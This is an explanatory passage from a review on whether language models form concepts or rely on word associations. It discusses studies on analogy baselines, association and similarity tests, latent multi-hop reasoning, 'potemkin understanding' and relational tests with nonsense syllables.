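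According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in how it relates to other concepts. Most people who use $f = m \cdot a$ can say little about what force or mass is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration constrain one another. The theory also explains why a change in one concept spreads to others. For example, once credit cards count as payment, we know without being told that we can buy stamps with them.

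Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal these roles because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to reconstructing a moving system from measurements of one part of it. A long enough record of one quantity can sometimes recover the shape of a system with many. For example, one reading of a pendulum's position doesn't tell you which way it is swinging, but two readings in quick succession do. They also cite studies in which models trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, and in which researchers aligned the word representations of two languages well enough to translate between them without starting from a dictionary. The octopus on the undersea cable lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what one looks like, just as someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O lacks part of the role of "water".

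This evidence cannot establish everything the theory requires of a model. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, conceptual role has traditionally included sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Colour geometry and word alignment show which representations are close together, but not whether the model represents how a sword is related to a scabbard. Piantadosi and Hill list inference and combination among the areas where models needed to improve, and they regard the whole question as empirical.

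Even if meaning requires reference, a language model's words might still refer to things. We can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because we belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mandelkern and Linzen with suggesting that models might be able to refer to things through the same community. It also reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

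### Networks built to form concepts

Two recent projects tried to build concept formation directly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, designed CATS Net, which has two modules. One takes a concept code of just 20 numbers, $c$, and turns it into a set of gates $g(c)$, each between 0 and 1. The other looks at features $x$ of a picture and answers yes or no. At each layer the gates multiply the features,

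$$z = x \odot g(c),$$

so the code for "apple" turns the second module into an apple detector, and another code turns it into something else. Training alternates between adjusting the modules and adjusting the codes.

On new photographs from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 by category, where guessing would give 0.5. The codes mattered most when the network was small. With one layer per module, accuracy was 0.793 with fixed random codes and 0.954 when Guo and colleagues let the network learn its codes. This fits the compression argument, since a small network gains most from a well-organised set of concepts.

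They also tested whether a code could carry a concept to another network. In each of 100 pairs, a "teacher" learned 100 categories and a "student" learned all but one. A third network learned to translate the teacher's codes into the student's. Given only the translated code for the missing category, students averaged 0.729. In a separate experiment, networks trained with word representations as codes averaged 0.747 on a category whose name and pictures were both left out of that training. This resembles Harnad's zebra, which a person recognises from a description alone.

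These results are weaker than they look, because in all of these networks the module that evaluates pictures gets its features from an image network that had already learned to classify ImageNet's categories. That network had probably already learned many of the "missing" categories, or closely related ones. The codes also fail to separate visual similarity from co-occurrence, as a concept should. Some categories ended up close together because they look alike, such as snakes and worms, and others because they appear together, such as palm trees and the sea, or tulips and butterflies.

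Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller (2026), in *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways*, asked instead what words contribute. Their network imitates 12 areas of the human cortex, and its main learning rule strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. They trained it on ten concrete and ten abstract concepts, with three instances of each. The design follows earlier work by Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2021), in *Modelling concrete and abstract concepts using brain-constrained deep neural networks*. All instances of a concrete concept, such as "hammer", have some features in common. Instances of an abstract concept have features in common only in pairs, as with three beautiful things:

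| Instance | Round | Human | Moving | Called "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loved one's eye | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sunset | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The features "round" and "human" occur together in one case out of three, too seldom to become firmly linked. "Round" and the word "beautiful" occur together in two out of three, so each feature can become linked to the word, and through the word to the other features.

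After 10,000 training trials without words, the circuits for concrete concepts stayed active for 5.9 time steps and those for abstract concepts for 3.9. In a second experiment, the networks first learned concepts and words separately. Once Dobler and colleagues presented them together, the abstract circuits went from staying active for about 3 time steps to 10 within some 70 trials, and many neurons began to respond to all three instances. *New paper*, Freie Universität Berlin's account of the group's 2024 study, illustrates the idea with democracy, a word we use for a show of hands, a referendum and an election, although they share no single feature.

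Networks that learned concepts and words together from the start took an average of 51 trials to link abstract words to their concepts, compared with 41 for concrete words. This delay of about a quarter is close to the delay of about 30% in people, though a simulation this simple could match that figure by luck.

Vygotsky also thought that words make concepts possible, but these circuits may be closer to his complexes, since all three instances share only the name. Dobler and colleagues tested the networks on their training patterns, so the experiment can't show whether the circuit for "beautiful" would respond to a fourth beautiful thing. They caution that associating words with instances may not be the main way people acquire abstract concepts.

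A single purpose-built network can refute a claim that something is impossible. Colunga and Smith's network, for example, shows that learning from correlations can produce a rule that applies to new cases. But Guo and colleagues designed CATS Net with a separate place for concepts, and Dobler and colleagues chose which features the instances would share. A general language model has no such compartment, and its training text is far messier, so only tests on that kind of model can show whether it forms concepts.

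### Two ends of one scale

Some of these researchers doubt that there is a sharp line between association and abstraction. Colunga and Smith found that children of about two accepted a spoken word as a name when it came from a person's mouth, but not from a tape recorder. They also accepted animal sounds as names for animals. The children had a general idea of what a word is, but it still included incidental details from their own experience. Colunga and Smith presume that such details drop out with further learning, which would place association and abstraction at two ends of one scale. Piantadosi and Hill likewise see no moment at which "water" went from meaningless to meaningful. A commenter on Gelman's post mentions Herbert Simon's theory of movement in the other direction, in which people turn chains of reasoning they have worked out into quick associations.

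This middle view is plausible, but it fits almost any result unless someone measures a model's position on the scale. One way is to see how far the model's accuracy falls when the usual associations are missing or misleading. A model that relies on concepts would lose almost no accuracy, while one that relies only on associations would fall to the association baseline or below it. If the middle view is right, the loss would be partial and would shrink as training becomes more varied.

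If Hinton's argument is right, models with lower loss should do better on questions where the most strongly associated answer is wrong. If loss keeps falling but those scores stay flat, the models are finding shortcuts. For conceptual role theory, a better test is to change one concept and see what else changes. If a model has learned the role of "stamp" and is told that people now pay for everything in seashells, it should infer that stamps cost seashells, but not that letters are made of them.

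## Tests that a chain of associations can pass

A model that only follows associations gives the same answer as a model that has concepts whenever the most strongly associated answer is also the right one. To tell them apart, a tester first has to know what score association alone would get. That score is high on several popular tests of what models know about words and things, so a high score on them is weak evidence of concepts.

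### Working out the baseline

Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, use the question "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to …?" Adults usually answer "chicken coop", because people keep horses in stables and chickens in coops. A young child may well answer "egg". Suppose there are five options, with the following invented association strengths on a scale from 0 to 1.

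| Option | Link with "chicken" | Link with "stable" | Link with "horse" | A place for keeping chickens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egg | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| feather | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| coop | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes |
| beak | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.05 | No |
| farmer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | No |

If $s(c,d)$ is the strength of the link between the third word $c$ and an option $d$, a solver that relies on association picks

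$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{d}\, s(c,d),$$

which here is "egg". The association baseline is the share of questions on which $\hat{d}$ is correct. A solver that uses the relation picks "coop", even though two other options have stronger links with "chicken". But change the question to "cow is to milk as chicken is to …?" and both solvers answer "egg", so that question can't distinguish them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 60 of the cow-and-milk kind and 40 of the horse-and-stable kind. A model that gets 57 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 scores 77 overall, and so does a model that gets 47 of the 60 and 30 of the 40. The first model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% when association stops helping, while the second's falls only from 78% to 75%. The total score doesn't show this difference. A solver that only followed association would get all 60 of the first kind and none of the second, and one that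 guessed among five options would get about 8 of the 40.

The baseline also depends on which links the solver may use. In 2013, researchers showed that one could solve some analogies by arithmetic on word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the company that words keep. The famous example is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If all the vectors have length 1, looking for the word closest to $b - a + c$ means looking for the word $d$ with the highest value of

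$$\cos(d,b) - \cos(d,a) + \cos(d,c).$$

This is a sum of three links. If the invented strengths were cosines, "coop" would get 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.95 and "egg" would get 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.80. The solver now answers "coop" without any separate record of where people keep animals. The same sum can also be described as adding a "kept in" direction to "chicken", so the right answer alone doesn't show whether the solver used a relation. According to Johnson and colleagues, the method worked quite well for countries and their capitals but less well for animals and their sounds, or for parts and wholes.

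### Free and remote association

A free association test measures association itself. A person sees a cue word and gives the first three words that come to mind. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses two large collections of such answers. The Small World of Words has answers from about a hundred people per cue, and the LLM World of Words has a hundred repetitions per cue from each of three small models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a model's answers match people's, it has learned which words go together. However, Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, found only a moderate overlap between models' and people's answers for emotional words, and the models' answers were more predictable.

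Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, show that simple models can do well on such tests. One of their tasks is to pick the word that people most often associate with a cue. For "accept", the options are "receive", "love" and "souls". Fixed word vectors, which cannot process a sentence, often scored 80% or more, in the same range as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. The language models did better when they had to produce the word themselves.

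Some tests reward the kind of drifting association that Vygotsky saw in children's chain complexes. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model builds a chain of 20 words, linking each word only to the one before. The paper's example starts at "rock" and passes through "beach", "clock", "fire", "tree", "bark", "dog" and "shirt". "Bark" connects "tree" to "dog" only because it has two meanings. The score rises with each word's distance from the earlier ones, so a chain whose ends share nothing scores well.

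In a related test, people or models name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A simple algorithm that picks words by the distance between their vectors scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models averaged 81.1. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the language models, and 39 of its 40 answers included the word "quasar".

The Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick introduced in 1962, looks more demanding. The solver is given three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and has to find a single word that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". A solver could find it by collecting the words linked with each cue and choosing the one with the strongest links overall. Cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake are also common expressions, so a model trained to continue text has direct practice with each link.

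This strategy fails when a wrong word is loosely related to every cue. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found this mistake in Pythia and OLMo 3, two families of openly available models. When the answer was "fair", they preferred words such as "air", "snow" and "sky". These words belonged to the same general subject as the cues, but the right answer has to form an expression with each cue.

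The strongest models no longer have this problem. *CREATE* (2026) reports that they now score too high for the test to separate them. Schapiro and colleagues found that scores on a 30-question version mainly reflect a model's general ability. Once they controlled for that ability, the scores no longer significantly predicted how well models did at creative writing. So a high score shows that a model is capable, but not whether it noticed what kind of connection the cues required.

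### Odd one out

Similarity tests seem to come closer to testing for concepts, because things can be similar without ever appearing together. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a task in which people look at photographs of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context. A tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but when it is wine, the milk may pair with the wine as a drink.

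It may look as though the solver has to reconsider what milk is each time, but fixed similarities are enough. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) gives the rule it used to simulate a network's choices. If $z_x$ is the network's representation of object $x$, the rule takes the pair with the largest dot product,

$$\{a,b\} = \arg\max_{(x,y)}\; z_x^{\top} z_y,$$

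and leaves out the third object. Suppose that tomato and milk have a similarity of 0.5, milk and wine 0.7, tomato and wine 0.4, and the table 0.1 with everything. The rule pairs tomato with milk in the first case and milk with wine in the second, and no representation has changed.

The largest study of this kind is by Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models, covering 1,854 objects. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. Du and colleagues then scored each object on a small set of dimensions, 66 in all, chosen to reproduce the choices. Most dimensions were easy to label, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related".

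| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the 66 numbers predicted (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest rate possible, given that answers vary | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the numbers placed in the right one of 18 categories (guessing: about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

People had separate dimensions for red, white and round things, which the models mostly lacked. The models divided things more finely by kind, with dimensions for vegetables and for headwear.

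These results are evidence against the idea that a model has only separate links. A dimension that covers hundreds of animals captures what they share, though it is less clear that the dimension amounts to a concept. GPT-3.5 was given descriptions from WordNet, Google and Wikipedia, and such definitions often name the category, so matching words could explain some of its success. The task also has no right answers, so success means agreeing with people, who may themselves be judging by general similarity.

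The choice of objects matters too. With an abacus, a beetle and a bison, almost any way of grouping leaves out the abacus. The saw, hatchet and log from the story of the illiterate peasant would reveal more, because the saw goes with the log by association but with the hatchet by category. Triplets drawn at random from 1,854 objects will rarely contain such a conflict.

If a model has a settled concept, different tasks should also recover the same structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that this was truer of people than of models. Similarities derived from a model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in people's pairwise ratings, while those derived from its judgements of which of two things is more like a third accounted for 69%. This study and the one by Du and colleagues used early models. *Revealing emergent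 human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from newer models, but these still predicted people's odd-one-out choices less well than the 67.67% ceiling set by people's agreement with one another.

### Analogies with the easy items removed

Unlike most of the other studies, Johnson and colleagues measured how much association can explain. Their questions came from a Dutch learning game in which 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved 872 analogies. Each question has five options, all linked to the third word of the analogy. After removing 17 faulty questions, they tested eight language models in three steps.

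1. Each model received the full analogy.
2. Each model received only the third word, as in "chicken is to …?"
3. They rescored the full analogies, leaving out every question that the model had answered correctly from the third word alone.

The scores, published in July 2025, are percentages. The last column shows how the 12-year-olds did on the questions that remained for each model.

| Model | Full analogy | Third word only | Full analogy, remaining questions | 12-year-olds, remaining questions |
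|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 60 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| XLM-V | 59 | 28 | 51 | 55 |
| Command-R | 57 | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 56 | 29 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 52 |

On the full test, every model did at least about as well as the children. On the remaining questions, four of the eight models did worse than the 12-year-olds. The 7-year-olds scored between 10% and 15% on the questions left over from the three best models, which is worse than guessing. One would expect this if a strong associate drew the children away from the right answer.

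Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do, but that association does not fully explain their success. For the best models, the evidence of heavy reliance on association is weaker than the evidence that association is not the full explanation. A model that answers "chicken is to …?" correctly could have answered the whole question by association, but it may not have done so. Adults can certainly use relations, yet they got 57% of the questions right from the third word alone.

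The models in the table can be compared in the same way as the two invented models with 77 points. Claude's figures imply that, with the full analogy, it solved about 90% of the questions it could also solve from the third word alone, and 80% of those it could not. The corresponding figures were about 92% and 76% for GPT-4o, and about 91% and 73% for Gemini. These models did worse when the easiest association failed, but their scores fell far less than those of a solver relying only on that association would. Some of the drop may be because the remaining questions were harder.

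A stricter sceptic could object that the control removes only one link. "Coop" is linked to both "stable" and "chicken", so a solver that adds up links can still find it. Other results from the same study partly support this objection. Most of the models did better when the right answer was closer to the third word than the wrong options were, and when the two halves of the analogy came from similar subjects. Claude, the strongest of the eight models, was the only one that showed neither effect on the full set. This is a hint that newer models depend less on association, although all eight date from early 2025 or before. The models' mistakes also differed from the children's. Gemini's and GPT-4o's were somewhat closer to those of adults, but only four adults had answered each question.

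### What comes to mind for an abstract word

More recent models still don't make the same associations as people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) repeated two psychological experiments with 21 models. In the first, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. Another model then sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations.

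For each kind of answer, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the correlation between models and people across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. A high correlation for emotion means that the model lists many feelings for the same words that people do. Two groups of people would agree at about 0.97, but no model got above 0.38. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.26 each. In the second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and sorted the answers differently, the best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

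Models matched people more closely when they rated words. They rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 7 to judge statements such as "I relate this word to emotion". The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, where the highest possible was about 0.87, and on this task larger models did do better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8% when listing properties. So they had much of the relevant information but didn't use it as people do when answering freely.

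The gap does not prove that models lack these concepts. Listing what comes to mind is a form of free association, and the score measures whether a model's first associations are of the same kind as people's. Someone who thinks of courts and laws when hearing "justice" may understand it as well as someone who thinks of feeling wronged. Good performance on ratings does not prove that models have the concepts either, because "grief" and "emotion" occur together often enough for a simple association to produce a sensible rating. The gap matters more for the argument about grounding, since it concerns sensations and feelings that text-only models have encountered only as descriptions. But training on text does not fully explain the gap, because models that had not yet gone through the later training that turns them into assistants were moderately closer to people.

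### Chaining two facts

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. The first hop goes from the song to John Lennon and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Following the strongest association from Lennon might lead to the Beatles instead, so the question seems to require a particular relation at each step. Models do well on such questions when they can write out the intermediate step, so researchers often require an immediate answer to make the model work out that step internally.

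But a model can also answer a two-step question by association, without working out the intermediate step. *Imagine* and Yoko Ono appear together in many articles, and a model may have linked them directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" often occur together, and the United States would be a decent guess anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

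Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 sets of facts. In one set, Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also trained the models to answer the combined question for 450 of the sets, then tested them on the other 243. When asked questions such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, the models usually answered correctly if they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, although they recalled each separate fact perfectly.

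Llama answered some of the combined questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suspect that seeing both facts in one document during training let it link Russ directly with Showing, which would again be an association.

The clearest evidence that a model can combine facts came from joining an invented fact to a real one. After learning, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama could sometimes say who created her favourite language or when it was released. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions. No text could have linked Nadia with Scala's creator, so a direct association between them cannot explain the correct answers. But Llama answered less than a third of the questions it could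 have answered by combining everything it knew.

A model can fail to combine two facts even when it has learned both. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a large set of artificial facts but let it practise combining only some of them. It learned to combine new pairs if it had already used the second fact in other combinations, but failed if it had learned that fact only in isolation.

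The network completed the first hop correctly. Late in training, Zhang and colleagues could replace its internal state for the bridge with the state that the same item produced in a different fact, and the network still got the right answer. It therefore had a stable representation of the item, as a concept requires. But its later layers had mostly learned to turn such a representation into an output word rather than use it to look up another fact. Making the network run through the same layers twice substantially improved its performance on the failed cases.

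Large recent models do much better than GPT-4o did on Balesni's invented facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested models with questions that combine real facts that have little to do with each other, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts would mention Tesla and radon together. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

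| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Gemini and Claude come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models extra computation but no extra information. Without these added numbers, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly, and notes a small chance that Gemini sometimes produced reasoning he didn't see.

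Smaller models remain poor at combining two facts, even when the prompt states both. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the largest models of the standard transformer design reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Every model scored at least 99% when asked for a birth year that the prompt stated directly.

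The frontier results are hard to explain as a model following one strong association after another. To get from Tesla to radon, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then find the element with atomic number 86. However, the question specifies both relations, so the model never has to work out how two things are connected.

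## Tests that ask for a relation between words to be explained

Intelligence tests for people have long included questions that require the test-taker to explain how two words are related. The Wechsler scales, a widely used family of such tests, include the question of how an apple and an orange are alike. "Both are fruits" earns the full two points, while the vaguer "they're both food" may earn one. Harder pairs include a second and a month, or rewards and penalties. CLOSER's *ALSPAC age 8.5 similarities WISC III*, which describes how a British study tested children aged eight and a half, gives the example of hope and fear.

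Examiners generally give more points for naming a shared category than a shared use, and none for a loose link. On easy questions worth only one point, a category and a use score the same. TEDS's *7 Year Similarities Test Item Scoring*, a marking guide from a study of twins, gives the point for saying that a piano and a guitar are "musical instruments" or that you "play them both", but not for "in a band" or "both made of wood". These decisions are not always easy to defend, since "both have strings" also earns the point, even though a tennis racket has strings too.

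The illiterate peasant who put the log with the saw would score badly on these questions. He stated a true relation, but the marking favours category membership. Anyone who adapts the questions for a language model should therefore care less about the score than about whether the model can say what connects the words and whether it then treats new cases in line with that explanation.

### How explaining differs from chaining

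In the chain "tree", "bark", "dog", each word is strongly associated with the next, so the chain passes a test of those associations alone. If the tester instead asks what a tree and a dog have in common, "bark" is wrong, because they share only the word.

| | Chaining tests | Explanation tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the test asks for | The next word, or a word that goes with several others | What connects the words |
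| What counts as success | A link at each step | A statement that is true of all the things and fits how the solver treats new ones |
| What happens to a link that rests on a double meaning | It passes | A marker can reject it |
| Which shortcut remains | Choosing the strongest associate | Repeating a familiar definition, or naming a word linked to both things |

As the last row shows, a good explanation doesn't prove that a model has a concept either. "Fruit" is strongly associated with both "apple" and "orange", so a solver that adds up the strengths of associations would find that answer without any record that an apple is a *kind* of fruit. The answer may also have been in the model's training data, because websites about intelligence tests print sample questions with their solutions, and dictionaries define most of the words a tester might choose.

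Testers can make these shortcuts less useful by inventing words, which have no definition to recall and no history of co-occurrence. With real words, they can choose wrong answers that are as strongly associated as the right one. For example, "arrow" goes with "bow" and "target" as well as with "quiver". If the three links are equally strong, someone who completes "sword is to scabbard as arrow is to …" by association can only guess, and the association baseline falls to one in three.

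The most useful control is to compare the rule a model states with the rule it follows. Suppose the stated rule gives a verdict $r(x)$ on each new case $x$, and the model gives its own verdict $m(x)$ when asked about that case separately. Over $n$ cases, the fit between them is

$$\text{fit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i) = m(x_i)\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they don't. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables has the wrong rule, but will accept and reject poems in perfect agreement with it. A model that correctly says five, seven and five, then accepts any short poem about cherry blossom, has the right rule and a poor fit. To reveal the poor fit, the cases have to include poems on which the two come apart, such as a cherry-blossom poem with a syllable too many, which the stated rule rejects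 and the model accepts.

### Right definitions, wrong use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran a check of this kind. They treat a concept as a function $f^*$ that labels every relevant text as a valid use (1) or an invalid one (0). People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_h$, is small. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ that only someone with the right interpretation can answer:

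$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

This explains why we can learn a lot about a student from a short exam. But a model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would. The model could then answer every question in $S$ correctly even though $f \neq f^*$, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. If models can do this, exams written for people are not valid tests of what models understand.

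Definitions served as the keystone test. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then worked with the concepts it had defined correctly. It judged whether examples fitted a concept, produced examples under given constraints, and edited examples to make them fit or no longer fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then produced words that didn't rhyme and correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

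In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged, in a new query, which it was. The percentages below are plain error rates. The original scores for judging are twice the error rate, so that a score of 1 corresponds to guessing.

| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when producing examples | Wrong when editing examples | Misjudged its own examples |
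|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

(The 11% also covers two models that did not take the other tests.)

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting notions of the same idea. This fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which often contradicted themselves, but not DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 got half of the editing tasks wrong but almost never contradicted its own examples, so its mistakes look more like a consistent misunderstanding, or a disagreement with the people who marked the answers.

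Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic version. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and marked the answers. Its marks were wrong 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The researchers call the figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also overlook its own mistakes. But miscounting generations would also raise the figure, even if the model knew what a cousin is.

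A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the whole measure, arguing that students memorise definitions without understanding them, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. Vygotsky distrusted children's definitions for the same reason. The post also criticises the study for having no human comparison and for taking its material on psychological biases from 40 responses in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, a source it describes as hard to take seriously. Finally, it claims that the study inflates its numbers by doubling them.

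The missing human comparison is the most serious of these problems, because the claim is that no person would make this combination of mistakes. The complaint about doubling is only partly right. The post halves all three error rates, but according to the original table only the rate for judging examples was doubled, so the models did get about 40% of the other two tasks wrong. Asking for more than a definition does not help much. When Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone, which also required several correct judgements, passing it predicted further success only modestly better than a correct definition alone did.

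Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the percentages may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The study's more lasting result is that a capable model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it correctly. A tester therefore can't tell from the definition alone whether the model can use the concept.

### Relations between words that mean nothing

Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, replaced familiar words with nonsense syllables. In a typical problem, a model is told that COR is the same as WUG and that WUG is different from LOM, then asked whether COR is the same as LOM. The model's training is unlikely to have linked COR with LOM. The researchers wrote 1,364 problems and made ten versions of each, nearly always by changing the syllables, for a total of 13,640. Every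 answer was yes or no, so guessing would score 50%.

| Relation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than, less than | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Contains, is part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| Same, different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| Meaning passed along a chain | 69.0% | 82.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
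| Whether two relations are the same | 47.3% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

In the problems about passing on a meaning, one nonsense word means "yes", a second means the same as the first, and a third means the opposite of the second. The model has to say whether the third means "yes".

The gap between "more than" and "opposite" probably reflects how much a solver has to keep track of. A chain of comparisons has a definite answer only if all the links point the same way. With "opposite", each link reverses the result, so two opposites make a "same" and three make an "opposite". As chains of opposites grew longer, the Llama models fell to chance level, while the GPT OSS models lost about ten percentage points. All four models had instructions to answer only yes or no, but the GPT OSS models are reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they answer. Their lead may come from this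 ability rather than from a better grasp of what "opposite" means.

Raemaekers and colleagues then shuffled the statements, so that a chain no longer appeared in order. Most scores changed by only a few points, although GPT OSS 120B lost about five points in most categories and Llama 3.1 405B lost nine on passing a meaning along. A solver that relied mainly on the order of the syllables should have done much worse.

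The test in the last row of the table comes closest to requiring an explanation, because the model has to compare the relations themselves. For example, it is told that A is more than B and B is more than C, then asked whether A is to B as B is to C. The expected answer is yes. The Llama models scored below 25% on these comparisons, well under the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have answered no fairly consistently. That answer is defensible because, as Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge, A might be five more than B while B is twenty more than C. Adults who took an earlier, shorter test of the same type scored about 65% on analogies, compared with 80% to 90% on most other relations, so people also seem to find these questions awkward.

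Nonsense words remove the usual associations, but they don't make those associations conflict with the right answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to create that conflict by inventing languages with rules that clash with the patterns of normal text. They described each language to the models in ordinary English, without examples of correct output. For each rule, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo 2 and a base version of Llama 3 (trained only to continue text), plus 50 from Qwen3 with its written reasoning and 50 without.

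One test examined whether models merely echo the prompt, which listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one version, the model had to ignore the pairs and write an ordinary story. In the other, it had to write a story in a new language built from the same pairs. If models were only echoing, the pairs should appear about equally often in both. For GPT-4o, they made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in the typical ordinary story and 57% in the typical story in the new language. The figures were 0.6% and 71% for OLMo, and 2% and 63% for Qwen with reasoning. Base Llama rarely produced the pairs in either version, and chance could explain the difference between the two.

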